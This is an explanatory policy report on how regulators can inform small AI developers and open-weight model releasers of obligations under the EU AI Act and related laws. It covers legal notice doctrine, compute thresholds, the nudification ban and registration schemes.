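# Communicating safety obligations to small AI developers and open-weight releasers

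## What it takes for a developer to know a rule

Communicating a safety obligation means telling the people bound by a rule that it exists, that it applies to them and what they have to do. Large AI companies employ lawyers who watch for new rules, but small developers and most open-weight releasers do not. Small developers are people or firms with few staff and no compliance department who build, adapt or ship AI models or systems. Open-weight releasers are people and organisations who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for others to download. Many people are both. Governments publicise a law by printing it in an official journal, but few people in either group have ever opened one.

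For example, on 24 July 2026 the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The regulation entered into force three days later and postponed a 2 August deadline for "high-risk" AI systems, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade association for small developers. A small firm that had spent the spring preparing for that deadline therefore had six days to find out that it could slow down. ACT published its own explainer on 6 August, after the original deadline had passed.

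Developers have had more time to learn about the older parts of the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing AI models, about a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models. (Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks.) Of more than 4.2 million description pages, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or 0.033 per cent. Mentions are a poor measure of knowledge, because a releaser can comply without naming the law, many of the models carry no obligations under it, and the researchers kept only pages in English. Even so, the number is very small for a law that is two years old.

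### What the law presumes

Lawyers deal with this gap through constructive notice, the legal presumption that people know a rule once the government has officially published it. Actual notice means that somebody has told a particular person about the rule. In US federal law, the presumption rests on the National Archives' *Federal Register Act*. Filing a document with the office that prints the Federal Register, the government's gazette, is "sufficient to give notice" of the document's contents to anyone it affects. Until it is filed, the document does not bind anyone who has no actual knowledge of it. Filing is not enough where notice by publication is "insufficient in law", but the section does not define those cases.

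The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947) shows how far the presumption extends. In March 1945, wheat growers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied for crop insurance from a government-owned insurer. They told the local committee, which acted as the insurer's agent, that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land where they had earlier sown winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. Seven weeks earlier, however, the insurer had published a regulation in the Federal Register that excluded such reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, the insurer refused to pay, and the growers won before a jury and in Idaho's highest court.

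The growers lost at the U.S. Supreme Court. The majority accepted that they had reasonably believed what the agent told them, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But it held that the regulation bound them "regardless of actual knowledge". Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to hold that every farmer knows what the Federal Register contains, or even that it exists. He wrote that a farmer who kept up with it "would never get time to plant any crops", and doubted that the technical wording would have enlightened such a farmer much anyway. The majority's rule has lasted. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reported in *McFarlin v. Federal Crop Insurance Corporation* (1971) that its judges had spent a lot of time looking for a way around *Merrill* and had failed.

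But the Idaho growers were asking for a payment, and the majority relied on the courts' duty to respect the conditions Congress sets for spending public money. Punishing someone for breaking a rule they had never heard of is harder to justify, and ten years later the U.S. Supreme Court limited it in *Lambert v. California* (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Lambert had lived there for over seven years, had a conviction for forgery and had not registered. The trial court fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the prosecution had to show that she knew of the duty, or at least that she probably did.

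The majority kept this exception narrow. It covered "wholly passive" conduct in circumstances that gave Lambert no reason to ask whether she had to register, and the opinion distinguished her case from registration laws for business. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, expected it to remain an "isolated deviation". The exception would give little protection to a company that sells an AI product, since going into business ought to make a person ask about the rules. The hobbyist's position is less clear. Uploading a model is an act, but somebody who uploaded one in 2023, has not touched it since, and then falls under a new duty looks rather more like Lambert. Neither case involved software, and only a court could settle the point.

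EU case law sets out what a government must do before a rule binds anyone. The European Court of Justice's *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009) announced that an unpublished regulation cannot impose obligations on individuals. In *Skoma-Lux sro v Celní ředitelství Olomouc* (2007), the court held that EU legislation was unenforceable against individuals in a new member state if the Official Journal had not published it in that state's language. The Digital Omnibus duly appeared in 24 languages, but a releaser in Seoul or Jakarta, if the law applies to them at all, will not find it in their own.

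A regulator who can rely on the presumption still has good reasons to pay for letters, events and help desks. The presumption determines who bears the loss after something has gone wrong. That was enough in *Merrill*, because the treasury kept its money whether or not any farmer had read the rule. But a safety rule achieves nothing if the people it binds carry on as before, and a fine cannot recover a model that strangers have already copied. Outreach can also matter in court, because a record that a notice reached a developer is evidence of actual rather than constructive notice, and under *Lambert* a penalty may occasionally depend on the difference.

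The EU AI Act requires member states to run awareness-raising and training for small and medium-sized firms, and the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to run communication campaigns about the Act's obligations (the Commission's *Article 62* page reproduces the text). The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 143*, links these duties to protecting innovation by small firms. The drafting reflects that motive, since the training clause lists small firms, start-ups, deployers (those who use AI systems in their work) and local authorities. An unpaid individual who publishes a model is none of these, and may be covered only by the general campaigns or by the words "other innovators" in a neighbouring clause about advice.

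### The people and what they publish

Those individuals are a large part of the audience. They gather on hosting platforms, where people upload, describe and download models. When the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, it said the platform had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, and that over 200,000 companies used it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 3,030,698 models up to 2 September. Hugging Face (2026) had reported 13 million users and 2 million models for 2025, so a list of recipients becomes outdated within months. The 18 million users include people who only download models, so the number who publish them must be much smaller, and the number bound by any one law smaller still.

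The mix of developers whose models people use has changed quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and sorted the developers of the most popular models by type.

| Type of maker | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
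| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The developers in the data include firms of a few people, solo developers, academics who upload a model along with a paper, volunteer teams that exist only online, and hobbyists known by a pseudonym. It is also often unclear where they are based. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8 per cent of downloads and international or online groups for another 23.8 per cent, against 17.1 per cent for China and 15.8 per cent for the United States. More than half the downloads were therefore of models whose makers had no clear home country, which is a problem for a regulator whose powers and mailing lists cover only one country. These figures slightly understate the difficulty, because Longpre and colleagues left out every model with fewer than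 200 downloads, which removed over half of those on the platform, and a law may apply to the makers of those models too.

These developers publish what is essentially a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, copy it and change it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies the term "open-weight" to any release whose trained parameters people can download or run locally, regardless of how the developer handles the training data, code or licence. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original training cost. They can also quantise it, which means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They often upload the result to the platform as a new model under their own name.

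*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of modified models. One small language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's release, five by fine-tuning and the rest by quantisation. The other 128 were made by modifying other descendants.

A published model may come with a model card, a page that describes the model's purpose, training and limits. The card is the obvious place for a releaser to mention any legal duty. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67 per cent of models, and half of those cards had 238 words or fewer.

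### Four steps from publication to compliance

To follow a published rule, a developer has to hear of it, know that it applies to them, know what to do, and do it. An invented case shows how a person can fail at each step. Suppose a law requires anyone who publishes an image-generating model to build in a tool that marks the model's pictures so that software can recognise them as artificial. Rui, a dental technician in Porto, fine-tunes image models in the evenings and gives them away under a pseudonym.

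The developer may never hear of the law. He gets his AI news from a chat server and release notes, and he was on holiday the week someone mentioned the law on the server.

Or the developer hears of the rule but decides that it is meant for companies, because he earns nothing from his models and altered only a small part of something a large firm had trained. Real releasers make such mistakes, sometimes after a fair amount of reading. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a model card whose owner said the model was not a general-purpose one under the AI Act because its training had used less computing than the Act's threshold. The Act's definition has no such threshold. The figure comes from non-binding Commission guidelines, and someone had to search to find it. The Idaho growers also misjudged whether a rule covered them, even though they had asked the right office.

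Suppose instead that Rui accepts that the law covers him. The guidance asks for "machine-readable marking", so he adds a line to his model card saying that the pictures are artificial, but leaves the picture files unchanged. This failure is awkward for whoever runs the campaign, because Rui will sincerely report that he has complied. Cards on Hugging Face suggest that it may be common. About four in five of those that mention the AI Act include a short statement of compliance or responsibility, and most of these statements cover who is responsible but include little about how anyone complies.

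Finally, the developer may know exactly what to do and still not do it. The marking tool takes a weekend to install and slows the model down, and he doubts anyone will check. He would gladly mark one old model, but he has lost the password to the account.

More publicity would help Rui only in the first of these situations. Losses also compound from step to step. If 70 per cent of the people who reach each step get past it (the figure is made up), 24 per cent end up complying. Making sure that everyone has heard of the rule raises that only to 34 per cent.

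People do not always take the steps in order. Someone who already documents training data for their own reasons may fulfill a documentation duty without knowing about it. If Rui's fine-tuning software marked pictures by default, he would comply with a law he had never heard of.

Much of regulators' experience in taking people through these steps comes from small firms with a workshop and a physical product. Software that people can copy differs in three ways. Anyone can become a producer by modifying a copy. Withdrawing the original from a platform does not remove the copies that others have downloaded. And the maker may have no address or place of business, only an account name.

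## Deciding whom a duty binds, and saying so

Rui decided that the marking law was meant for companies, and one sentence at the top of a notice would have corrected him. People who receive an official message about AI want to know first whether it concerns them, and if they can't find out quickly, they guess. Some carry on because they guess that the rule does not apply, while others guess that it does and may spend their weekends on needless paperwork or take down a lawful model. Releasers do withdraw models with regulation in mind. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the owners of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, said they had retired both partly to get ahead of the AI Act.

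An authority can say at the top of its guidance whom a duty binds only if it has worked that out, which takes some effort under the AI Act. The answer depends on what a person published, how they built it, which licence they released it under, and sometimes how much computing power they used. Open-source developers had similar trouble with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software.

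### Models, systems and the duties attached to each

Much of the difficulty comes from the AI Act's distinction between models and systems, which few hobbyists would think to draw. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for people who publish models, explains that a general-purpose model becomes part of an "AI system" only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Different duties apply to models and to systems, and someone who offers both has both sets.

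On Hugging Face, a releaser can go from publishing a model to publishing a system in an afternoon. A releaser who uploads weights has published a model. If they then put up a Space (the platform's name for a small web application, often a demonstration of a model) where visitors type a request and get a picture back, they have probably published a system as well. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted 1,461,709 Spaces, nearly one for every two models.

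Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give usage information to developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models have to do only the last two. Open-source providers outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). These exemptions do not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but very few small developers will ever train such a model.

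Publishing weights does not by itself make a model open-source in this sense. According to WilmerHale, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. The provider also must not make money from the model, for instance by selling a second licence or requiring user data in exchange for access. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that a model loses the exemption if its licence restricts it to research or non-commercial use or limits the number of users. The licence may require credit to the author and include proportionate safeguards against high-risk uses.

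As a result, a small laboratory that chooses a non-commercial licence out of public spirit has more paperwork than one that lets anybody sell its model. Many releasers have not chosen a licence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare one in machine-readable form. They suspect that some publishers rely on the exemption without meeting its conditions.

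Article 50 applies to systems, and requires anyone who provides one that generates audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. The marking has to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking the cost into account (wording reproduced in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Chatbots and similar systems also have to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI.

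Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50, as the law firm William Fry points out. A model on its own falls outside the article, but the Commission encourages model providers to build in marking anyway, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to help national authorities, providers and deployers, so officials and developers at least work from the same text.

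Article 5 bans some AI systems and uses outright. The newest bans cover systems that undress real people or produce child sexual abuse material.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Threshold | Open-source releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53: documentation | General-purpose models | None in the Act; 10²³ operations in the Commission's guidelines | Copyright policy and training-data summary only |
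| Article 50: marking output | Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | None | No exemption |
| Article 5: ban on nudification and child abuse material | Systems intended to produce it, or able to and lacking adequate safeguards | None | No exemption, but the type of release affects what counts as a reasonable correction |

Firms with staff must also take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI. The European Union softened this duty in the Digital Omnibus, so firms no longer have to ensure that their employees' understanding reaches a sufficient level.

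Whether all this applies to an unpaid individual is less certain than it appears from the table. The Act exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. That covers someone who makes birthday cards with an image generator, but not the person who published the generator. A publisher may be exempt for a different reason. The Act defines making a model or system available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A start-up that gives away weights to attract customers is doing that, but a dental technician who uploads image models in the evenings may not be. So Rui might be right about the real law, although he was wrong about the invented one. Only the courts can finally settle what counts as a commercial activity.

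Who should write to a developer also depends on what the developer has published. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). Ireland alone has 15 such authorities, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A developer in Ireland who publishes a model and a demonstration page could hear from both the AI Office and an Irish authority, or from neither if each leaves it to the other.

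### Where a fine-tuner stands

The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative test for general-purpose models. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer does) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a small developer has good reason to treat them as the working rule.

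The number is only an indication, and a narrow model can exceed it without being general-purpose. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives the Commission's example of a model trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems, which falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The European Commission also used the guidelines to clarify when somebody who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. The test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This is again an "indicative criterion", as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) puts it. A modifier who exceeds that threshold has to document only the modification.

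To apply the test to a language model, a developer can use a standard estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

If a large company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above 10²³ FLOP, so the company is probably the provider of a general-purpose model. A third of the training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

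Suppose Annelies, a consultant in Ghent, fine-tunes this model on 50 million tokens, about as much text as four hundred novels. Her training takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. She would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

Rui works with images, so he would do better to count the time his hardware runs. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ in 48 hours at full speed. If he cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, and it is not one of the systemic-risk models, the guidelines let him use a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²², as the threshold instead. His card would need more than ten years to reach that threshold.

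The calculations matter to whoever writes the notice because they show that almost no reader will have to do them. The Commission's text is long, and its discussion of the open-source exemption runs from page 21 to at least page 25 in the copy that PPC Land (2025) published. But an authority could tell most fine-tuners all they need in one sentence: "If you adapted somebody else's model on a few graphics cards, the documentation duties for general-purpose models almost certainly do not apply to you." The people who do need the formula mostly work at firms that rent large clusters of chips and continue training a model for months.

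The next sentence of the notice has to cover the duties that still apply. Falling outside Article 53 frees Annelies only from the duties of a general-purpose model provider. Her other duties depend on what she does with the model.

If she turns it into a chat assistant and offers it to clients, she becomes the provider of a system. She must then make clear to users that they are talking to software, and mark the text it produces. She may rely on marking built in by the company that trained the original model, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that she must still show that it works. She should test it, since her fine-tuning may have weakened it. The Commission has exempted some kinds of output, including source code and translations, although Stephenson Harwood adds that public and consumer-facing tools do not qualify.

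If Annelies sells the assistant to employers for screening job applications, she will also have to follow the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to such uses from December 2027. The original model's licence may give her contractual duties as well. Orrick expects original providers to consider what they should require of people who modify their models, such as passing on information about performance.

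But suppose Annelies uploads only the fine-tuned weights, with no interface. She is then probably not the provider of a general-purpose model, and she has not published a system. The answer to "does this apply to me?" is "probably not", and an authority should be willing to print it. Doing so saves thousands of people from reading instructions meant for someone else and gives them a reason to believe a later notice that they are bound, although officials may worry that reassurance will make people careless.

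### What the nudification ban requires of people who publish image models

Deciding whom a duty binds takes more care for image models. The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

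A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market for the purpose of producing such pictures. The provider of an ordinary image tool also breaks it if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A system's ability to produce such pictures is not enough on its own to break the ban.

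Popular tools have failed in this way. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. The watchdog also found that only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation, a figure that must cover many more tools than those nine. The tests show that in July a user needed no special skill to get this result, but they came months before the ban applied, so they do not show how many tools break it now.

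The European Union lists possible safeguards in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can use all of them. Fewer will last for an open-weight releaser, because anyone who downloads the model can delete a filter supplied as separate code, sometimes by changing a line or two. Cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse changes the weights themselves, so every copy includes those protections, although further fine-tuning can weaken them. William Fry suggests that a provider who relied only on contractual terms, such as a prohibition in the licence, would find it difficult to show that the safeguards were adequate.

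The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report. Under the preamble, corrections need only be reasonable for the particular system and how its provider released it, with open-source release given as an example. Legislators did not say what a hobbyist should do, but a sensible minimum would be an address for reports, a repaired version, and a warning on the old version's page.

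Whether the ban covers weights published on their own is less clear. Like Article 50, the ban applies to systems, and a model alone is not a system. But the legislators would probably not have mentioned open-source releases if they had expected all of them to fall outside the ban. The ban more clearly covers a model released with ready-to-run software and a demonstration page. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Until the final version appears, an authority cannot promise the releaser of a bare image model that the ban does not apply. It can tell them that the question is open and advise them to take precautions anyway.

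Examples would help such a reader more than the definition. The publisher of a model that paints only landscapes has nothing to worry about. A model that draws only cartoon figures is also outside the ban on intimate images, which covers only realistic depictions. The ban on child abuse material has its own definition, so a notice should not extend the reassurance to it. If Rui publishes a tool that takes a photograph of a real person and changes their clothes, he needs safeguards. Anyone who publishes a tool for making realistic nude pictures of consenting adults has to distribute it in a way that lets users collect and demonstrate consent.

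William Fry advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether their system foreseeably produces banned material, with evidence that they have tested the safeguards. For Rui, that could be a page of notes. If an authority passes this advice on, its notice should tell people not to test for child abuse material by trying to generate it. A conscientious hobbyist might try this, but it can itself be a serious crime, and the European Union leaves room for such testing only where national law provides a defence.

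### Exempting small producers, moving the duty, or informing everyone

Lawmakers can avoid much of this work by leaving small developers out. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, binds only developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The original training run of Annelies's 8-billion-parameter model used about 1/140 as many operations as the threshold. Developers don't cross that threshold by accident. Those above it employ lawyers, and there are few enough of them for an official to contact each one directly.

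California also has a law that binds small developers. AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. As enacted, it has no threshold for size, revenue or computing power, covers systems that people can use for free, and counts fine-tuning as a modification that can trigger the duty. If Annelies opens her assistant to Californians, she may therefore have to publish a summary that Article 53 does not require of her in Belgium, and a campaign built around SB 53 would not reach her.

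Small-business groups have a good argument about cost. ACT cites Commission impact assessments that put compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, and points out that a later deadline does not reduce that cost. A large company can spread it over millions of customers, but a five-person firm cannot. ACT mostly won lighter versions of the duties, including simpler documentation for firms with up to 750 employees, but no relief from the rules on general-purpose models. It had also asked for templates and practical tools, and says it got mostly changes to the legal text. That complaint suggests that some of its members have as much trouble working out what the rules require as complying with them.

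The cost argument for exempting small firms is weaker where compliance is cheap. If a free tool can mark an image generator's output, a firm's size is a poor reason for leaving the images unmarked. The argument also depends on firms being able to tell that they are exempt. The Act's open-source exemption spares releasers some documentation, but they have to understand licences and monetisation to know whether it applies to them.

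Advocates for open-source developers worry mainly about liability for other people's misuse. A releaser has no contract with most of the people who download a model, cannot stop them from misusing it, and may earn nothing from it. If the law holds releasers liable for every misuse, the careful ones will be the first to stop publishing. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the nudification ban was still under negotiation, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse their systems or jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). It also called for further protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions.

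The final text partly addresses this. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban if someone defeats them in an unforeseeable way. But the safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification, so a releaser cannot ignore one that is already circulating on forums. Nobody has yet settled whether an hour of fine-tuning counts as a significant modification, which matters a great deal for open-weight releasers.

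Those who fear small but dangerous releases point to undressing tools. One person with a graphics card can fine-tune an image model to make one, and would fall below any threshold based on staff, revenue or computing power. The harm to the woman in the picture is the same whoever made the tool. A compute threshold may make sense for dangers that appear only in very large models, but it would exempt nearly everyone the nudification ban is meant to stop. The objection to size thresholds therefore seems decisive for that kind of harm.

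Lawmakers can also place the duty on a larger company between the small developer and the public. A company that trains a widely used model can build marking into it once, and thousands of fine-tuners can benefit without having read about the duty. An app store can refuse to list a tool. The Brussels Times reported that on the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading. The Commission did so under a separate law for online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Sending four letters to companies with legal departments costs much less than running a campaign aimed at every maker of an image tool.

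But the larger party cannot do everything. A fine-tuner can damage the marking that the original company built in, deliberately or not. If one platform turns a maker away, the maker can move to another or share files in a private chat group. A platform that would face penalties for its users' mistakes may also remove lawful models to be safe, which is hard on small releasers with nobody to argue their case.

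The remaining choice is to bind everyone and tell them so. The EU has done this with the nudification ban and with marking, and in both cases has also put some pressure on larger companies. This approach takes the most work to communicate, but it is the only one that gives a regulator a claim against the individual maker of a dangerous tool. It suits duties where a small release can do serious harm and an official can state the core of the rule in one line, such as "do not publish a tool that undresses real people". It is much less suitable for documentation duties, because one hobbyist's missing paperwork does little harm and the duties take a long time to explain.

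A legislature that binds everyone should include the cost of informing them in the cost of the law. Despite the Act's awareness-raising duties, the Commission's guidance on the nudification ban was still a draft when the ban began to apply. Until the final version appears, an authority writing to the maker of an image model must rely largely on the regulation's preamble.

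## Finding the developers and releasers

Once an authority has decided whom a duty binds, it needs to know where to send the notice. It will rarely find a ready-made list of people who publish AI models, so officials have to build one from records kept for other purposes.

Company registers are the obvious place to start. Annelies, the consultant in Ghent, should be in Belgium's, with a business address. But registers sort firms by broad industry codes, and a company that trains models usually has the same code as one that writes payroll software. If an authority wrote to every software firm in the country, it would bother thousands that have nothing to do with AI and still miss the design studio that fine-tunes models for its own products, as well as Rui, whose models are a hobby.

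Some countries make website owners identify themselves, including Germany, where almost every site must have an imprint, a page with the owner's current contact details. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, used imprints to write to website owners about a privacy fault. They dropped 3,225 of the 7,979 faulty sites they started with. Roughly a fifth of the dropped sites, or about one in twelve of the original list, had no imprint, and another fifth gave an address abroad. Imprints are still better than addresses collected automatically. In some earlier studies that took email addresses from domain-name records or guessed standard ones beginning with "webmaster", more than half the messages bounced.

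Imprints help find firms that sell a product from their own site, but many open-weight releasers have only a Hugging Face page, which may show little more than an account name. App stores have more information about their developers, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the large ones to collect a name, address, telephone number and email from businesses that sell to consumers. That would cover Annelies if she released her assistant as a phone app, but not somebody who uploads bare weights. Hosting platforms have records of far more releasers, but often hold only an email address, which outsiders cannot see.

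An authority can contact many foreign companies through the authorised representative that the AI Act requires them to appoint in the EU. Most open-source providers are exempt from this requirement, so an authority cannot reach many foreign open-weight releasers this way. Nor can it reach providers who have never heard of the Act, because they will not have appointed a representative.

### Making people register

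A legislature can also require people to identify themselves. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2015) announced an online register for hobbyists who owned drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. The register opened on 21 December. People who already owned a drone had until 19 February to register, and anyone with a new one had to register before its first flight. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA registers 300,000 drones* (2016), the agency waived the $5 fee for the first month to encourage people to register, and owners who flew unregistered after the deadline risked a fine and possibly criminal charges.

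The FAA had 181,000 registrations by 6 January and close to 300,000 after a month, The Washington Times (2016) reported. It is hard to say what share of owners had registered. According to an article on JD Supra (2015), a site where law firms publish, Americans were expected to buy between 500,000 and 1 million drones that holiday season alone, on top of those they already had. But some people own several drones, and existing owners still had four weeks left to register. The figures show that hundreds of thousands of hobbyists will give a government their names within weeks if the form is short and free.

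The point of sale is a good place to reach drone owners. Some members of the task force that advised the FAA thought registration there would produce the most compliance, according to Lin (2015) in *Drone Registration, Part III*. The majority believed the agency could not require it, because the statute concerns operating an aircraft. Shops can still choose to give buyers a leaflet. The task force also proposed a software interface that would let drone makers' apps send registrations directly to the government's database (DroneLife, 2015). For open-weight releasers, the equivalent of the point of sale is a hosting platform's upload page, where an AI authority could use the same kind of interface.

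Germany has had a harder time with companies. NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. It covers firms with at least 50 employees or annual revenue above €10 million, according to heise online's *The clock is ticking* (2026). The German law that implements it took effect on 6 December 2025 and gave firms three months to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Two BSI officials, Blok and Nissing (2026), said in January that the office would supervise about 29,500 more organisations. The BSI did not tell firms whether they were among them. Each had to work that out for itself, according to the law firm Heuking's *NIS-2* (2026).

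A BSI spokesperson told heise online (*BSI*) that about 11,500 had registered by the deadline of 6 March. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the office then wrote to industry associations that it expected the rest to register by 31 July, but this was not a formal extension. *Doch keine NIS2-Registrierungslücke; Kuriose Änderung am KRITIS-Dachgesetz* (Born, 2026) gives the figure for July, and *Ein Jahr NIS-2* (Löw, 2026) gives the figure for September.

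| Date in 2026 | Organisations registered | Share of the 29,500 expected |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 4,500 | 15% |
| 6 March (deadline) | 11,500 | 39% |
| 1 July | 19,058 | 65% |
| End of September | 20,141 | 68% |

Some of the missing firms had probably never heard of the law. In a BSI study in late 2025, almost half of German companies did not know the term "NIS-2", although many of them were probably too small to be covered. Other firms knew about the law and chose not to register. Scherschel, in *21st BSI Security Congress*, reports that the BSI knows of several companies that made this choice after consulting their lawyers and top management. The procedure probably discouraged registration too. According to heise online's *Fines now possible*, a firm first had to open a business account using a certificate from the tax authorities' online system, and the law also requires technical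 details such as ranges of internet addresses.

The table may also greatly overstate how many firms are missing. In August the German government said that the expected total of 29,850 was only a Federal Statistical Office estimate based on data for 2019 to 2022, and that it did not currently see a registration gap. If that estimate was right, a third of the firms are still missing nine months after the law took effect, but if the true number is nearer 20,000, almost all of them have registered. The BSI evidently thinks some firms are missing, because it is now contacting those it believes should have registered and has taken steps towards fining those that failed to.

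Austria, which passed its NIS2 law later, faces the same uncertainty. Its economic chamber, the WKÖ (2026), estimated in early December that the law covered about 4,000 firms and that about 1,300 had registered, with a month left to register. An authority looking for open-weight releasers would be worse off than either country, because it would lack even an old statistical estimate to compare its register with.

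The American and German figures are not directly comparable, because hobbyists and companies have different reasons to register or hold back. But a drone owner could tell whether the rule applied by weighing the drone on a kitchen scale, while a German firm had to classify its sector, staff and revenue. A register of AI developers would need a simple test more like the one for drones, such as "Have you published a model that makes realistic pictures of people?"

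A register cannot deliver the first notice, because people have to hear about the duty to register before they can be on the list. It becomes useful later, when a rule changes at short notice, as the high-risk deadline did in July. Registration also has a drawback for hobbyists that companies do not face, because some who publish under a pseudonym would rather stop, or move to a site without identity checks, than give a government their name. Requiring it just to improve paperwork therefore seems unjustified, though it may be justified for tools that can create fake nude images of real people.

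### Looking people up by hand

An authority without a register could have its staff look developers up. Maass and colleagues did this for their German websites, and finding and recording the contact details took an average of 75 seconds per site. At the same speed, covering the 3 million models on Hugging Face would take

3,000,000 × 75 seconds = 62,500 hours,

or about 37 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. If the platform keeps growing by about a million models a year, twelve people would have to work full time just to keep up.

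The true figure could be lower, because one account may hold hundreds of models and an official would need to look up its owner only once. But the German researchers were working with pages that had to show an address, and a model's page doesn't have to. Most searches for somebody like Rui would end at a pseudonym. The researchers also had three people visit every site independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. Repeating that check would add to the hours.

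A list also goes out of date while people are compiling it. The German collection took six months, and in that time roughly 1,000 of the 7,979 sites corrected the fault or went offline.

### Whom to contact first

Officials therefore have to choose whom to look up, and they can easily do a first sort with the platform's own data. Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's public interface. Each record gives the account name, number of downloads and creation date, and often has tags for the model's task, its licence and the model it derives from. Without the model cards, the whole collection was about 500 megabytes, small enough for a laptop.

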